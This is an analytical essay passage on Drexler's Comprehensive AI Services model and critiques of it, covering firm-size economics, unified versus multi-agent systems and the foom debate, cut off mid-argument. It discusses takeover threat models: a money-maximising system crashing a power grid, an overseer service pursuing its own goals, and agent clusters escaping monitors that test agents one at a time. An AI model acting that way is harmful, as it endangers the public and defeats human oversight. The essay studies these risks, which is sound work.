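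Learning centrally also has practical advantages, which Drexler illustrated with self-driving cars. A thousand cars that pool their records gather a given amount of experience in a thousandth of the time one car would need, and they share the cost of training. If developers promptly fix the cause of each new error, any particular car has at most about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the one that encounters it. A version that stays the same after release is also easier to test. Drexler accepts that one system can both learn and act, so separating the two is good engineering practice that developers could abandon.

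Drexler thinks basic research, the fastest part of this loop, can run at machine speed with little human guidance, because it produces algorithms and components that need not act on the world. Applications do affect the world, but their developers have to find out what people want anyway. The arrangement is safe only if experimental systems are cut off from the world. Drexler gives the example of a system with free access to the internet that is trained to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts. It might bet on falling prices and then crash a power grid.

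### Covering the space of tasks

Nobody can list every task in advance, so the pool of services needs a way to handle unforeseen requests. Drexler pictures tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together, and services as tiles that each cover a region. A broad service is a large tile, and a gap between tiles represents tasks that no service can yet perform.

When no existing service can handle a request, Drexler has broader and slower services take over. The request first goes to a metalearning system, which has learned how to train new systems for a family of related tasks. If that system can't help, the request goes to research and development services that search through designs, training methods and data. The first customer has to wait and pay for the development, but later customers can use the finished service at once.

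Drexler also suggests how a computer might match tasks to services. Deep learning systems already represent images, sentences and products as vectors, or lists of numbers, arranged so that similar things have similar lists. Closeness is commonly measured by cosine similarity, which multiplies two lists entry by entry, adds the results, and divides the sum by the magnitudes of both vectors. For a task at (0.9, 0.1, 0.4), a service at (0.8, 0.2, 0.5) scores 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, while a service at (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) scores 0.28. Real systems use tens to thousands of numbers for each item.

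Searching through such lists is fast. Drexler cites an algorithm that finds a hundred near neighbours among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds, and reports that the retailer Alibaba uses it to recommend products from a catalogue of billions. But finding similar products is easier than predicting how well a service will do a task it has never tried, and he treats matching tasks to services as a topic for researchers to explore. He argues that the picture of tiles would be useful even if another matching method worked better.

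Drexler's evidence for specialisation includes a 2017 translation system. One part of it sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of several thousand small networks, which he calls experts. The experts started out alike but came to specialise in different features of the text during training. He concludes that systems learn to divide labour even on tasks that look indivisible. That seems right, but the experts were trained together as parts of one network, so they show that specialists can be useful inside a system, which is weaker support for separate systems.

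This makes developing new services the most important service. If it handles unfamiliar tasks poorly, the pool isn't general, however many services it contains. Drexler doesn't think this requires a single general mind, because development services would also delegate their work to narrower services, including some that develop the development services themselves. He calls this regress "loopy, not infinite".

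### Agents as products

Drexler expected people to build many agents, such as self-driving cars, and he counted stable agents with bounded tasks among the services. He disputed that AI has to advance through a general agent that improves itself. People who expected such an agent usually thought either that self-improving AI would almost unavoidably become one, or that it would be too valuable not to build. But the agent is avoidable if automated research can improve AI without any machine improving itself, and if development services can supply any ability on request, a general agent would offer customers little they can't already get.

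Drexler added that having one agent do the research doesn't make the research simpler. The agent would still have to design, train and test systems, and its builders would also have to fit all of this into a single machine that runs itself. Critics reply that a unified system may work better than separate parts, which would give builders a reason to build one despite the extra work.

The risk of a takeover depends most on the order of events. Before a machine could make itself into an agent more capable than the rest of the world, it would have to be good at developing AI. Drexler expected its makers to notice this ability and use it in their ordinary research, so very capable services would be in use before anyone built a general agent. This is a good argument about what developers would do with the ability first, but it doesn't show that they would share the results.

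An agent that arrived late would be powerful by present standards, though perhaps not by those of its own time. Bostrom used "superpower" for a strategic ability, such as hacking, in which one agent substantially exceeds the rest of civilisation combined. Drexler contrasts this with a "supercapability", an ability that far exceeds what exists today. An agent that hacks far better than any human has a supercapability, but it has no superpower if equally good security services already protect the world's computers.

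That protection would take deliberate work in advance. Drexler proposes that services compete as attackers and defenders in simulations that tilt the physics toward the attackers but give the defenders much larger resources. People would install the defences that win by a wide margin, watch for dangerous physical capabilities and enforce limits on them. The defenders' great advantage is that they can prepare unopposed. Drexler presents this as something a well-prepared world could achieve, and leaves open how rival powers would agree on it.

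Services also make dangerous agents easier to build. A pool of services that can develop anything can develop a general agent, and Drexler thought it likely that someone would do so "unless actively prevented". Criminals could also use powerful services without building such an agent. He also worried that a group of services might start behaving like an agent without anyone intending it, and he called for more research on avoiding this.

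### Speed, breakthroughs and the size of a lead

Drexler wrote that as machines take over more research tasks, AI development could reach a pace that "has no obvious limits". He expected familiar harms, such as system failures, abuse and economic disruption, to arrive sooner than people thought, partly because of the hardware already available. He compared AI systems with the brain on narrow tasks such as vision, speech recognition and translation, and estimated that a machine performing a quadrillion calculations a second, which cost about $150,000 in 2017, might exceed the brain's basic capacity. If so, affordable computers were already powerful enough for human-level work and mainly lacked the software.

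Drexler often uses the word "incremental," mostly for automation that takes over research one task at a time. This use of the word is compatible with large innovations, because automating a single task may require a large discovery.

Drexler writes that the path to comprehensive services needs no technological discontinuity, which does not rule one out. He quotes the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton on how much several slightly new ideas can achieve when they work well together. He expects a technology capable of enormous surprises to produce smaller surprises first, which would give researchers some warning.

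Drexler doesn't state Hanson's premise that most progress comes from many small innovations, and his model of AI services works without it. Comparing services with AGI agents, he notes that discussions of such agents usually assume an unexplained breakthrough in machine learning, and that a model of AI services could assume the same breakthrough. A very large discovery would then make the services much better.

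Drexler finds it hard to imagine one system with more AI capability than the rest of the world, because developers can run any design in many copies, train the copies on different data and use them alongside other systems of similar quality. But he accepts that one organisation could lead by a wide margin. Fast progress based on private tools could open large gaps between groups, and applying AI to AI research could put the leader far enough ahead of the runner-up to gain "decisive strategic advantages".

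Both answers can be true. A company could own nine-tenths of the world's AI capability in the form of ten thousand services of about equal power. Each service would have less than a ten-thousandth of the total, so none would come close to outmatching the rest, but the company would have nine times as much capability as everyone else combined. If CAIS is right, a lone machine is unlikely to take over the world, but whether an owner could do so depends on other factors, such as how quickly rivals can copy the owner's tools. Drexler writes that automated research is compatible with either outcome.

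### Forecast and advice

Drexler's slides describe the model as "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". In the report, Drexler says the description and the prescription are compatible, since developers are more likely to adopt a safety strategy that follows what they already do. The two should still be judged separately, because the advice can be good even if the forecast is wrong.

| Subject | What Drexler predicts | What he recommends |
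|---|---|---|
| AI research | Machines will take over more of it, and progress will speed up | Give more attention to research automation |
| Design of systems | Developers will build broad systems from specialised parts | Write safety guidelines that keep them doing so |
| Human control | Leaders will probably keep strategic decisions for themselves | Build models that predict human approval, to help people supervise AI |
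| General agents | Someone will probably build them unless others prevent it | Use advanced services to study them and defend against them |

Drexler's forecast about leaders distinguishes tactics from strategy. He expects people to hand fast tactical decisions to machines, as they already do in missile defence and high-frequency trading. Strategy leaves more time, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also offer a human leader a list of excellent options. The forecast is plausible as long as leaders can tell good advice from bad, but Drexler admits that competition may reward systems whose advice is merely appealing.

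Drexler writes several times that advanced services "will (or readily could)" come before advanced agents, which is both a forecast and a piece of advice. If a leading developer built a general agent first, the forecast would be wrong, but Drexler could still say that services would have been the easier and safer route. Evidence about what companies build therefore tests only the forecast. To test "readily could", someone would have to show that separate services can match a unified system at a similar cost.

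### The 1988 papers and the later essays

Drexler had been thinking about large systems without a central controller for three decades. In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler (1988) proposed that programs inside a computer system could trade with one another, and called such systems "agoric", after the Greek word for a marketplace. They observed that computer science, like society, has to bring together scattered knowledge and coordinate many actions, and that societies had been working on this problem for millennia. Prices can combine many parties' local decisions into behaviour that works well overall.

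A companion paper, *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (Drexler and Miller, 1988), worked out some of the mechanisms. In its design, programs bid for processor time in an auction, so no central scheduler needs a fixed list of priorities. The design also uses bargaining over storage to find and remove unwanted data that refer only to each other. Such data can look as if they are in use though nothing else needs them, and they are harder to clear out when they sit on the machines of owners who don't trust each other. Agoric, a software company that republishes the papers, describes the traders in this market as software agents, so the early version already had many agents and no central controller.

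Like the 1988 papers, the 2019 report describes many specialised programs that work for one another. The papers relied on prices, while the report relies mainly on automated development and the matching of tasks to services. This difference affects who ends up with power, because a market needs separate owners who trade, while one company could run a whole pool of services as an internal department.

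Large language models arrived soon after the report, and a single one can write, translate, program and hold a conversation. Drexler had not anticipated them, but he thinks his abstract model fits them quite well. In June 2025 he published "Orchestrating Intelligence", an essay about how specialisation changes AI, in his online newsletter, *AI Prospects*. In the subtitle, he writes that in the emerging AI ecosystem "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role". A very broad model would then be one more service, which talks to people and passes work to other services. That is a sensible way to fit such models into CAIS, but it makes CAIS harder to refute, because any general system that works alongside narrower ones can now count as a specialised service.

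Drexler's view of recursive improvement has changed little. According to *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a guide to his recent work, that work explains why recursive improvement of AI looks much more inevitable than "recursive self-improvement". In a May 2025 essay, "Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race", Drexler argued that AI development and its military uses are so uncertain that countries would be safer seeking stability through cooperation than pursuing a lead.

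## How large one AI service would have to be

If a single general system does a wide range of tasks much better or more cheaply than Drexler's separate services, customers will buy it, even if the separate services would be safer. Hanson discussed this problem in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, posted on 14 February 2019, a few weeks after Drexler's report. He treated it as a question about the size of firms.

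Hanson began with Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels, who expected capitalism to impoverish workers. They also expected one monopolist to dominate each industry, and the monopolists to merge into a few giants that ran nearly everything. Hanson compared this with the common belief that wars naturally end with one empire ruling the world. He noted that many people still find the prediction about firms plausible, and that they worry much less about an economy of small firms, where outsiders can see more of what each firm does and competition keeps it in check.

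To Hanson, fear of AI seemed to follow the same pattern. People imagined a few powerful systems with hidden beliefs and values, and Drexler answered that AI is safer as many specific services. Each service's task is so narrow that finishing it would hardly require taking over the world. Hanson added that separate firms would often supply these services. This emphasis is his own, since Drexler's model works just as well if one company owns them all.

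Hanson then restated in economic terms the objections of Drexler's critics, who thought that efficiency might create large natural "lumps" among the services. Economists study the same problem in firms as "make or buy", the choice between doing a task inside the firm and purchasing it from others. A firm does better to do a task itself if the task must be coordinated tightly with the firm's core decisions or is hard to specify in a contract. Without such reasons to be big, Hanson wrote, smaller tends to be more efficient, and so most scholars today don't share Marx's expectation. He acknowledged that people also fear big firms for their market power, collusion and political influence, but said that efficiencies of scale are one of the standard worries.

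Hanson thought AI researchers ignored this history because they pictured AI as a "glorious new shiny unified thing" unlike earlier software or business. Beginning programmers also overestimate how easy it is to build large systems without much structure. The machine learning of the time had less visible structure than the software it replaced, but Hanson pointed out that even the best systems still had a lot, and he expected systems of much wider scope to need more.

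### What the critics wrote

Hanson quoted Peter McCluskey's review and said he had found two other critics. They were Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, and Richard Ngo. An online copy of Hanson's post prints Ngo's words straight after Shah's without naming Ngo, so they look like Shah's. They come from *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Ngo, 2019), which Ngo published on 12 January after several conversations with Drexler.

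Shah's main objection concerned end-to-end training, in which developers train a whole system at once to turn raw input into the final result. In a structured system, by contrast, designers decide what each part passes to the next. A structured speech translator might turn a recording into text and then translate the text. The text leaves out tone of voice, so the second part can't detect sarcasm that depends on it. A system trained end to end can keep whatever information helps, including information its designers never thought of.

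In his summary of Drexler's report, Shah wrote that end-to-end systems had already outperformed structured systems in computer vision and language processing and seemed to be doing so in robotics. He agreed with Drexler that services would come first, because structured systems tend to be available sooner and need less computing power. He disagreed about how long services would stay competitive, because he expected a single general agent to outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one.

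A commenter, Wei Dai, doubted that they would last even that long. He wrote that if some services needed a general-purpose reasoner, it could also replace many of the narrow services, and the world would already have moved past Drexler's model. Shah replied elsewhere in the discussion that machine learning seemed very good at learning tasks but very bad at learning explicit reasoning, which was one reason to expect services to come first. Language models have since become much better at reasoning, so Dai's point looks stronger now than in 2019.

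Ngo gave two arguments about efficiency. First, he thought that many complex tasks don't divide easily, and used his own post as the example. While writing it he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, draw on wide background knowledge and revise the impression as he went. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas and another write the essay. Second, he observed that people use mostly the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services needed similar faculties, it would be more efficient to unify them, and even more so if the unified service could learn new tasks as quickly as a person does.

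An indivisible task sets a minimum size for the service that does it, but that minimum could still be far below what anyone would need to fear. If understanding Drexler and writing about him can't be separated, for example, one service has to do both, but it doesn't also have to design bridges. Only the argument about shared faculties gives a reason to join tasks that have little to do with each other.

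An invented example shows the limits of that second argument. Suppose that learning to read documents well takes 90 units of training, and that learning to review contracts, sort insurance claims or answer customers takes another 10 units each. Training three systems from scratch would take 300 units, while training one system to do all three jobs would take 120. But a developer could also train the reading part once, copy it three times and give each copy its own 10 units, which would produce three separate services for the same 120 units. Shared faculties are therefore a much clearer reason to share training than to build one system that does everything. A system that needed no extra training for a new job would save at most the 30 units of job-specific training and the wait for it.

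Hanson's reading of Ngo was also a little unfair. Ngo objected to requiring that people specify an AI system's modules, or even understand them, when the system might learn a better division for itself. Drexler needs each service to do a known task because otherwise, as Ngo pointed out, each lobe of a human brain would count as a service and the whole brain would be no safer. Ngo wrote that he was not arguing against modular AI, but Hanson's excerpt left that out. Hanson's complaint that the critics expected AI without much internal structure therefore doesn't apply to Ngo, who allowed for plenty of structure that nobody can understand.

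Ngo was most worried about the overseer, the system that would combine the modules. Combining services for an unfamiliar task seems to require broad knowledge of the world and long-term plans. If the overseer has goals of its own, it can use the other services to pursue them. Ngo expected Drexler to reply that the overseer would itself consist of bounded services, in which case they would again disagree about whether a system divided in this way can compete. Ngo also expected firms to remove people from the process to work faster. Once a chief executive can't improve on the advice of one AI or the execution of another, the firm has little reason to keep the executive, and it might give the combined system an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats.

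McCluskey was less sure than either. In *Drexler on AI Risk*, he distrusted his own temptation to compare a unified agent to a driven entrepreneur and a set of services to the post office. The comparison suggests that the agent would be more eager to improve, but it treats AI as if it were human. He also thought that Drexler's approach to a project such as curing cancer, in which people divide the work into narrower goals and check each one, might delay the cure by hours or by months. He expected most people to accept the delay for safety, though he found it an unsettlingly close call.

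McCluskey proposed testing Drexler's claim about modularity by counting the independently trained machine-learning modules in a self-driving car. The count should be above ten if Drexler was broadly right and below ten if he was wrong about modularity. McCluskey searched briefly and found no clear answer. A low count would be evidence against Drexler's account of how engineers build services, but it wouldn't show that anyone needs a general agent, because a car with a single module would still be a product that only drives.

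### Make or buy with two AI services

The economist Ronald Coase asked in 1937 why firms exist, given that people can buy almost anything in a market. He answered that using a market has costs. Buyers have to learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that suppliers keep them. A firm grows as long as organising one more task internally costs less than buying it.

Oliver Williamson later explained that purchases are especially costly when one side has to invest in something useful only to the other and no contract can cover everything that might happen. Suppose an AI supplier spends months adapting its system to one customer's unusual records. The work is worthless to anyone else, so the customer can threaten to leave unless the price falls. A supplier that foresees this may refuse to do the work, which gives the customer a reason to build the system itself.

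Now suppose a toolmaker needs Japanese manuals that comply with Japanese safety rules. A general AI service does the translation and the safety check for $5 a page. A specialised translator charges $2 and a specialised checker $1, which saves $2 a page. But the specialists have to pass pages back and forth, and each handover costs 50 cents for sending background, clearing up terms and settling who caused an error. The saving therefore covers four handovers a page.

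| Handovers per page | Two specialists | One general service | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.50 | $5 | Specialists |
| 4 | $5 | $5 | Equal |
| 6 | $6 | $5 | General service |

Separate services can easily divide the work on a page that needs only one check. But if every change of wording raises a new safety question and every answer changes the wording, the page has to go back and forth many times, and one service should do all the work. This adds the effort of passing work between services to Ngo's point about tasks that don't decompose.

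AI can lower both the cost of handovers between specialists and the price of a general service. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to reduce the costs of searching, communicating and contracting. If a handover in the example fell to 10 cents, the specialists could exchange a page twenty times before losing their advantage. But if the general service's price also fell, to $3.20, specialising would save only 20 cents, which two handovers would use up. Cheaper communication between machines therefore favours separate services only if its cost falls faster than the specialists' price advantage shrinks.

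Shahidi and colleagues predict significant shifts in what firms make and what they buy. Under Coase's theory, firms could shift toward either making or buying, because AI can make it cheaper to manage work inside a firm as well as to buy it from outside.

### A firm, a model and an agent

The 50-cent handover cost is partly contractual, such as deciding who pays for an error, and partly technical, such as giving the checker the reasons for the translator's word choices. If the toolmaker bought both suppliers, it would no longer have to negotiate contracts with them, but the checker might still lack information it needs. One jointly trained model could remove the technical problem even for customers who still buy it from an outside firm.

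Make-or-buy theory is mainly about ownership, while Shah and Ngo were writing about training and computation. The danger that worried all of them involves goals. These give three boundaries, which may not coincide. A trained model here means the set of numbers that training produces, and a computer can run many copies of it.

| Unit | What holds it together | What it can span |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | Common ownership and management | Thousands of models and services |
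| Trained model | Joint training | Thousands of customer firms, through separate copies |
| Goal-directed agent | Pursuit of one goal over time | Several models and tools from different firms |

We can't infer how large a model will be from Hanson's evidence about firms, because an economy of small firms could rent all its intelligence from copies of one model. A large model also doesn't have to be a large agent, since its copies can work for customers with opposing aims, such as a buyer and a seller in the same negotiation. However, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Distributional AGI Safety* that agents running on the same underlying model may be less at odds with one another, which would make them easier to coordinate than a group of human workers.

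Narrow services can also make a firm more centralised. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, describe an expert system that the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies installed in the 1980s. It determined when each shop mixed dough, which cookies it baked and when it handed out free samples. The software had a bounded task and no goals beyond it, so it fits Drexler's definition of a service well. It also moved these decisions from shop managers to headquarters. An economy could therefore follow Drexler's advice about software and still move towards the concentration that worried Marx.

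### Whether firms stay small

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig challenge Hanson's reasons for confidence about firm size. They start from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people who can't pass it all on. They model how AI would change this inside a business.

In the simplest version, a headquarters and two local managers run assets such as cafés. The factor λ measures how much joint direction raises the return on a manager's effort. The fraction α is how much of the return from working with headquarters a manager could still earn alone. When headquarters owns the cafés, the part of a manager's incentive that depends on ownership is λ/6. When the managers own them, it is 1/6 + α/2, because an owner has something to fall back on if talks with headquarters break down. The managers' incentives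 are therefore stronger under central ownership if

λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters also has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so this condition is enough to make central ownership more efficient. If managers could earn a fifth of the return on their own, joint direction would have to raise returns by more than 60 percent.

Hayek's argument applies when a café is useless without knowledge that only its manager has. Headquarters then gains nothing from owning the building, so the manager should own it. AI weakens this argument by turning more of that knowledge into data that anyone can copy.

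Headquarters also needs to be able to use the data. The economists extend the model to N managers, of whose assets headquarters can handle only K, and find that central ownership is sure to be more efficient if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 21 managers and α still at a fifth, the threshold falls from 3.66 if headquarters can handle seven assets to 1.22 if it can handle all 21. An AI that reads every shop's records at once could therefore make a much larger firm efficient, even if the benefits of coordination stayed the same.

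That is a problem for an argument from the history of firms. If firms stayed limited partly because managers could absorb only so much information, their history shows only what happens while that limit lasts. However, the model is only a theory, and it assumes that every combination of assets is equally rewarding to coordinate. The economists also list opposing forces. Knowledge can travel from headquarters to the branches as easily as from the branches to headquarters. Local systems can react faster than distant ones, and even machines can't write contracts that cover every event.

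The record on market concentration is mixed. Economists often measure concentration by the share of sales that goes to an industry's four largest firms. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that in American retail this share rose from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. Across the private sector it has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s, which David Autor and other economists linked in 2020 to the rise of "superstar firms". Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite research by James Bessen finding that heavy spending on software tends to come before gains in market share.

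These figures show rising concentration, which counts against Hanson's expectation, but the levels are still low enough to mostly support it. After half a century of business computing, four firms together have well under half of American retail sales, whereas Marx expected one firm to have nearly everything. National figures can also mislead about local competition, because most of the increase in retail concentration since 1990 came from chains expanding into new areas, where they may add to shoppers' choices. The ten largest American firms now make up about 38 percent of the stock market's value, double their share in 2010, but share prices reflect expected worldwide profits and don't measure control of any one market.

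Another of their findings, more relevant to AI, is that firms that invest heavily in information technology have grown mostly in sales and much less in staff. A firm that runs on software can copy a good process everywhere without hiring and supervising proportionally more people. If the need for supervision helped keep firms small, AI could weaken that limit further. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig caution that these trends needn't hold for more powerful AI, and most of the data predate businesses' use of language models.

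### General models and teams of agents

By 2026 a single general-purpose model could do many jobs that had once needed separate systems. Shahidi and colleagues illustrate the change with Netflix, whose recommendation software has fixed kinds of input and output, so it can't advise a viewer on investments even if viewing habits contain useful clues. An agent built on a language model accepts any request a person can put into words. This supports Ngo's argument about shared faculties and Dai's remark about a general reasoner. It also counts against the version of Drexler's model in which developers build a separate system for each task, though it doesn't show that the general models are single agents with goals of their own.

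Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, think that general intelligence may first arise from a group of agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone. They call this a "patchwork AGI" and cite Drexler's report as a precedent. They argue that the most capable models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. They expect specialised models to stay slightly cheaper even if the best models become much cheaper. Progress would then depend on systems that send each task to the right agent.

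Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. A coordinating agent asks one agent to find company filings and market news, a second to extract the figures, and a third to write and run code that analyses trends. The coordinator then combines the results. They conclude that the group can do financial analysis although no single agent in it can.

The example is weaker than it looks, because the agents differ mainly in the tools they have. One agent with a search engine, a document reader and a way to run code might do the whole job. Shahidi and colleagues describe Google's Deep Research, which works roughly like this. It takes a request in ordinary language, searches the web repeatedly, evaluates what it finds and writes a report, all without supervision of the intermediate steps. The agents in a team could also all be copies of one model. Such a team would support the services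 view if we count agents, but the unified view if we count models.

The need for abilities that no single system has is also becoming a weaker reason to use teams. In late 2025, Tomašev and colleagues pointed out that most models were limited to software tasks that take a person less than three hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR, a group that measures the length of the tasks AI can complete, added a model whose limit it estimated at 16 hours or more. This doesn't affect the argument from cost, since a customer with a simple job still has no reason to pay for the strongest model.

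In direct comparisons so far, single agents have done better than teams on many tasks. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite a 2025 study by Mert Cemri and colleagues as evidence that teams of language-model agents often fail to beat a strong single agent and can even make answers less accurate. They also cite work by Nguyen and colleagues in which one search agent did better than several multi-agent designs. These results support Shah's expectation that unified systems would win once they became good enough. Make-or-buy theory would predict this result if the members of a team run on similar models, since the team has the added work of coordinating and gains little from specialising.

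The results are less informative about Drexler's claim that services can supply general ability. Even a strong single agent uses search engines, databases and code interpreters, each of which performs a bounded task. A fair test of task lumpiness would give a unified system and a group of real specialists the same tools and budget. It would also vary how often the parts of the task depend on each other, because a test with only one kind of task could favour either side. The manual example suggests that the specialists should win when there are few handovers.

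Common technical standards help the specialists. Tomašev and colleagues cite the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol. They think such standards let agents find each other's skills and combine them, and may add as much to general capability as improving individual agents. In the manual example, a standard makes each handover easier. Hanson argued in 2008 that commercial developers would settle on shared standards, and they have begun to. The protocols are evidence that developers want systems to work together, though they don't show that the combinations outperform a single system.

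Even if services can easily hand work to each other, something still has to decide which service does what. If 20 services all deal directly with each other, they need 190 links, one for each pair. If each deals only with a coordinator, they need 20. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use this difference to explain the appeal of a headquarters, which can also discipline a member by cutting it off from the whole network. The same reasoning applies to a pool of AI services, so the coordinator is the most likely place for a large lump of power to form.

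This is close to Ngo's worry about the overseer. It also means that a service's size depends on how it is measured, because a coordinator may do very little of the work itself while directing all the rest. Tomašev and colleagues think a better coordinator could suddenly turn a network of existing agents into a generally intelligent system. They also allow for a gradual change, or for agents that trade skills without any coordinator. They suggest watching for tasks that a group can do but no member can do alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information. Monitors who tested each agent separately could miss such a system.

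### Who supplies the models

Shahidi and colleagues divide the suppliers of AI agents into two kinds. Some, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, build foundation models, which are large general models. Others, such as Harvey and Sierra, adapt models made by others. Training a foundation model has a high fixed cost, while most of the cost of running an agent rises with use.

High fixed costs favour large suppliers. If a model costs $1 billion to train and each answer costs one cent to produce, a supplier that sells 10 billion answers has an average cost of 11 cents per answer, while one that sells a trillion has an average cost of 1.1 cents. A small rival with equally good engineers could still be unable to match the larger supplier's price. This advantage comes from economies of scale, which Hanson mentioned and then left aside. It has little to do with contracts or close coordination, the main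 reasons for size in his account of make or buy.

*The AI Regime* (Moggi 2026) describes AI as a concentrated industry marked by growing scale, accumulated learning and control of infrastructure. The market for agents might still have room for many firms. Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether successful suppliers of agents will have to build their own foundation models. If they do, the agent business will probably become about as concentrated as the model business already is. Otherwise, many firms could compete using private data or knowledge of a particular trade, but would depend on a few model builders for access.

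Hanson's advice in 2019 was to remove the policies that make technology firms bigger than efficiency requires. He listed four causes:

- incentives to form patent pools, in which firms combine their patents;
- the fixed cost of complying with regulations;
- taxes and rules that apply to exchanges between firms but not within them;
- a lack of common-carrier rules in new network industries.

If complying with regulations costs $10 million a year, a firm with $1 billion in revenue spends 1 percent of it on compliance, while a firm with $10 million spends all of it. A tax on sales between firms also gives a customer a reason to do a supplier's work itself. Removing these burdens would help small suppliers, but it would not lower the cost of training a foundation model, so his advice applies better to firms that adapt models than to firms that build them.

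Common-carrier rules address the problem more directly. They require the owner of a network, such as a railway, to serve all customers on similar terms. Such a rule could stop an AI model builder from refusing access to agent firms that compete with it. Shahidi and colleagues identify the terms of access as one of the main influences on who can supply agents at all, so the rule would matter even if only a few builders survived. But it covers only what a builder offers for sale, so a developer that kept its best model for its own research would not have to give rivals access to it.

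## The case that one system could pull far ahead

Most arguments for a decisive lead begin with a developer that keeps its best AI for its own research. The developer might find a large insight into how minds work. Its system might cross a threshold at which many earlier advances suddenly yield results. Or a modest head start might compound until rivals can't catch up. Hanson's argument that progress comes from many small, shared innovations is strongest against the large insight and weakest against compounding.

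### A large insight

In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky gave six reasons to think that powerful insights into the architecture of minds remain undiscovered. Hanson listed them with his responses in *Debating Yudkowsky*.

| Yudkowsky's reason | Hanson's response |
|---|---|
| People who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others, which suggests a common factor | Able people may marry each other, skills may complement each other, or brains may differ in some general chemical resource |
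| People make many specific errors in reasoning | Every mind trades accuracy for speed and cost, and the errors may do little harm in real choices |
| Humans have completely dominated chimpanzees | Humans could accumulate insights through culture, helped by language, free hands and wider travel |
| Chimpanzees can't work as scientists in human society | People with low IQs can't either, and there is no reason to think they lack a special architecture |
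| The invention of science brought progress in many fields | Science needed enough people and communication, and no change in brains |
| Researchers who aim at general AI focus on architecture and share little content | Most AI researchers collect small insights, and one small group's focus doesn't show that architecture pays |

Hanson mostly offered alternative explanations and did not rule out such insights. For example, brain chemistry might explain why mental abilities are correlated, but he gave no evidence that it does. His response about science is stronger, because science took off far too quickly for changes in the brain to explain it.

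The chimpanzee example is the most important, because it is the only known case of one kind of mind leaving another far behind. Yudkowsky attributed the human lead to a better brain design. Hanson thought it needed no big advance in architecture. In his view, culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support, and humans had reached that point while chimpanzees had not and could not catch up by copying. He also pointed out that chimpanzees seem clever enough for many simple human jobs but don't do them, which he explained by saying that most animals refuse to take orders.

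The argument resumed in October 2017, after the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a new version of its Go program. Earlier versions had used one neural network to suggest moves and another to evaluate positions, and had learned from expert games before playing against themselves. AlphaGo Zero had a single network, with no features designed by hand, and learned which moves tended to win only by playing against itself. After three days it was better than any human. It used four of Google's specialised AI chips and was the strongest version yet.

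In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. The program got better when its designers discarded all the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries. As he understood Hanson, such knowledge was supposed to prevent rapid gains. Hanson had also expected AI companies to depend on many specialised suppliers of components, whereas AlphaGo Zero was simple and came from one laboratory. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to being far beyond human players, without any AI improving itself. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not predicted such fast progress and had lost money betting against it.

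Yudkowsky also anticipated the objection that Go is a closed world in which a machine can create its own practice, while most real work depends on facts that somebody has to discover. He replied that people had needed centuries to learn what the program learned in three days, even though they had all the relevant facts about Go. He saw no good reason to assume that a fast learner would be slow to absorb facts about the world.

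Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks. Computers sort lists far better than anyone can, and linear regression, a standard way of fitting a line to data, predicts better than people do in many fields. AlphaGo Zero was one more such tool, and he doubted that general AI would need only a few more. Most software solves problems through complicated combinations of simple tools, and managing that complexity is usually harder than finding the tools.

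Hanson accepted that both views were hard to disprove. He thought the best evidence would be how complex the strongest broad systems turned out to be. By that standard, AlphaGo Zero provides little evidence, because it was a narrow system. But it does weaken the claim that progress in a field has to build on what people already know about it, at least where a machine can practise easily and always learns whether it won.

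The program is also weak evidence for a large secret insight. Yudkowsky suggested that if others couldn't reproduce it, the reason was Google's chips, DeepMind's skill at making existing ideas work, or both. One of those ideas was the ResNet, a published design for very deep neural networks. A laboratory might therefore get ahead using ideas that everyone has, if its rivals lack the hardware or practical knowledge to use them.

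### A threshold

Hanson's explanation of human dominance gives some support to a different argument for a decisive lead. If culture has little effect until it has enough support, and then has a very large one, many modest changes in hands, speech and habits could together have put one species permanently ahead. His explanation is a real example of the missing gear that Issawiki describes.

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) illustrates thresholds with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built in a Chicago rackets court in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which may split other atoms and release more. If *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is below 1, every chain of splitting atoms dies out. Each added layer of bricks raised *k* a little, because a neutron then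 had more chances to hit an atom before it escaped.

Fermi calculated that the pile would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers, so his team inserted rods that absorb neutrons and then drew one out in small steps. After each step, the number of neutrons rose and levelled off. After the last step, it kept rising, doubling every two minutes for 28 minutes and growing about 16,000-fold. At that point *k*, the average number of new fissions caused by each fission, was only 1.0006. The 57th layer was much like the 56th, but adding it allowed the reaction to keep growing instead of levelling off.

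The same arithmetic would apply to research if each improvement in AI led, on average, to *k* further improvements. When *k* is below 1, a hundred improvements made by people lead to 100/(1 − *k*) in total:

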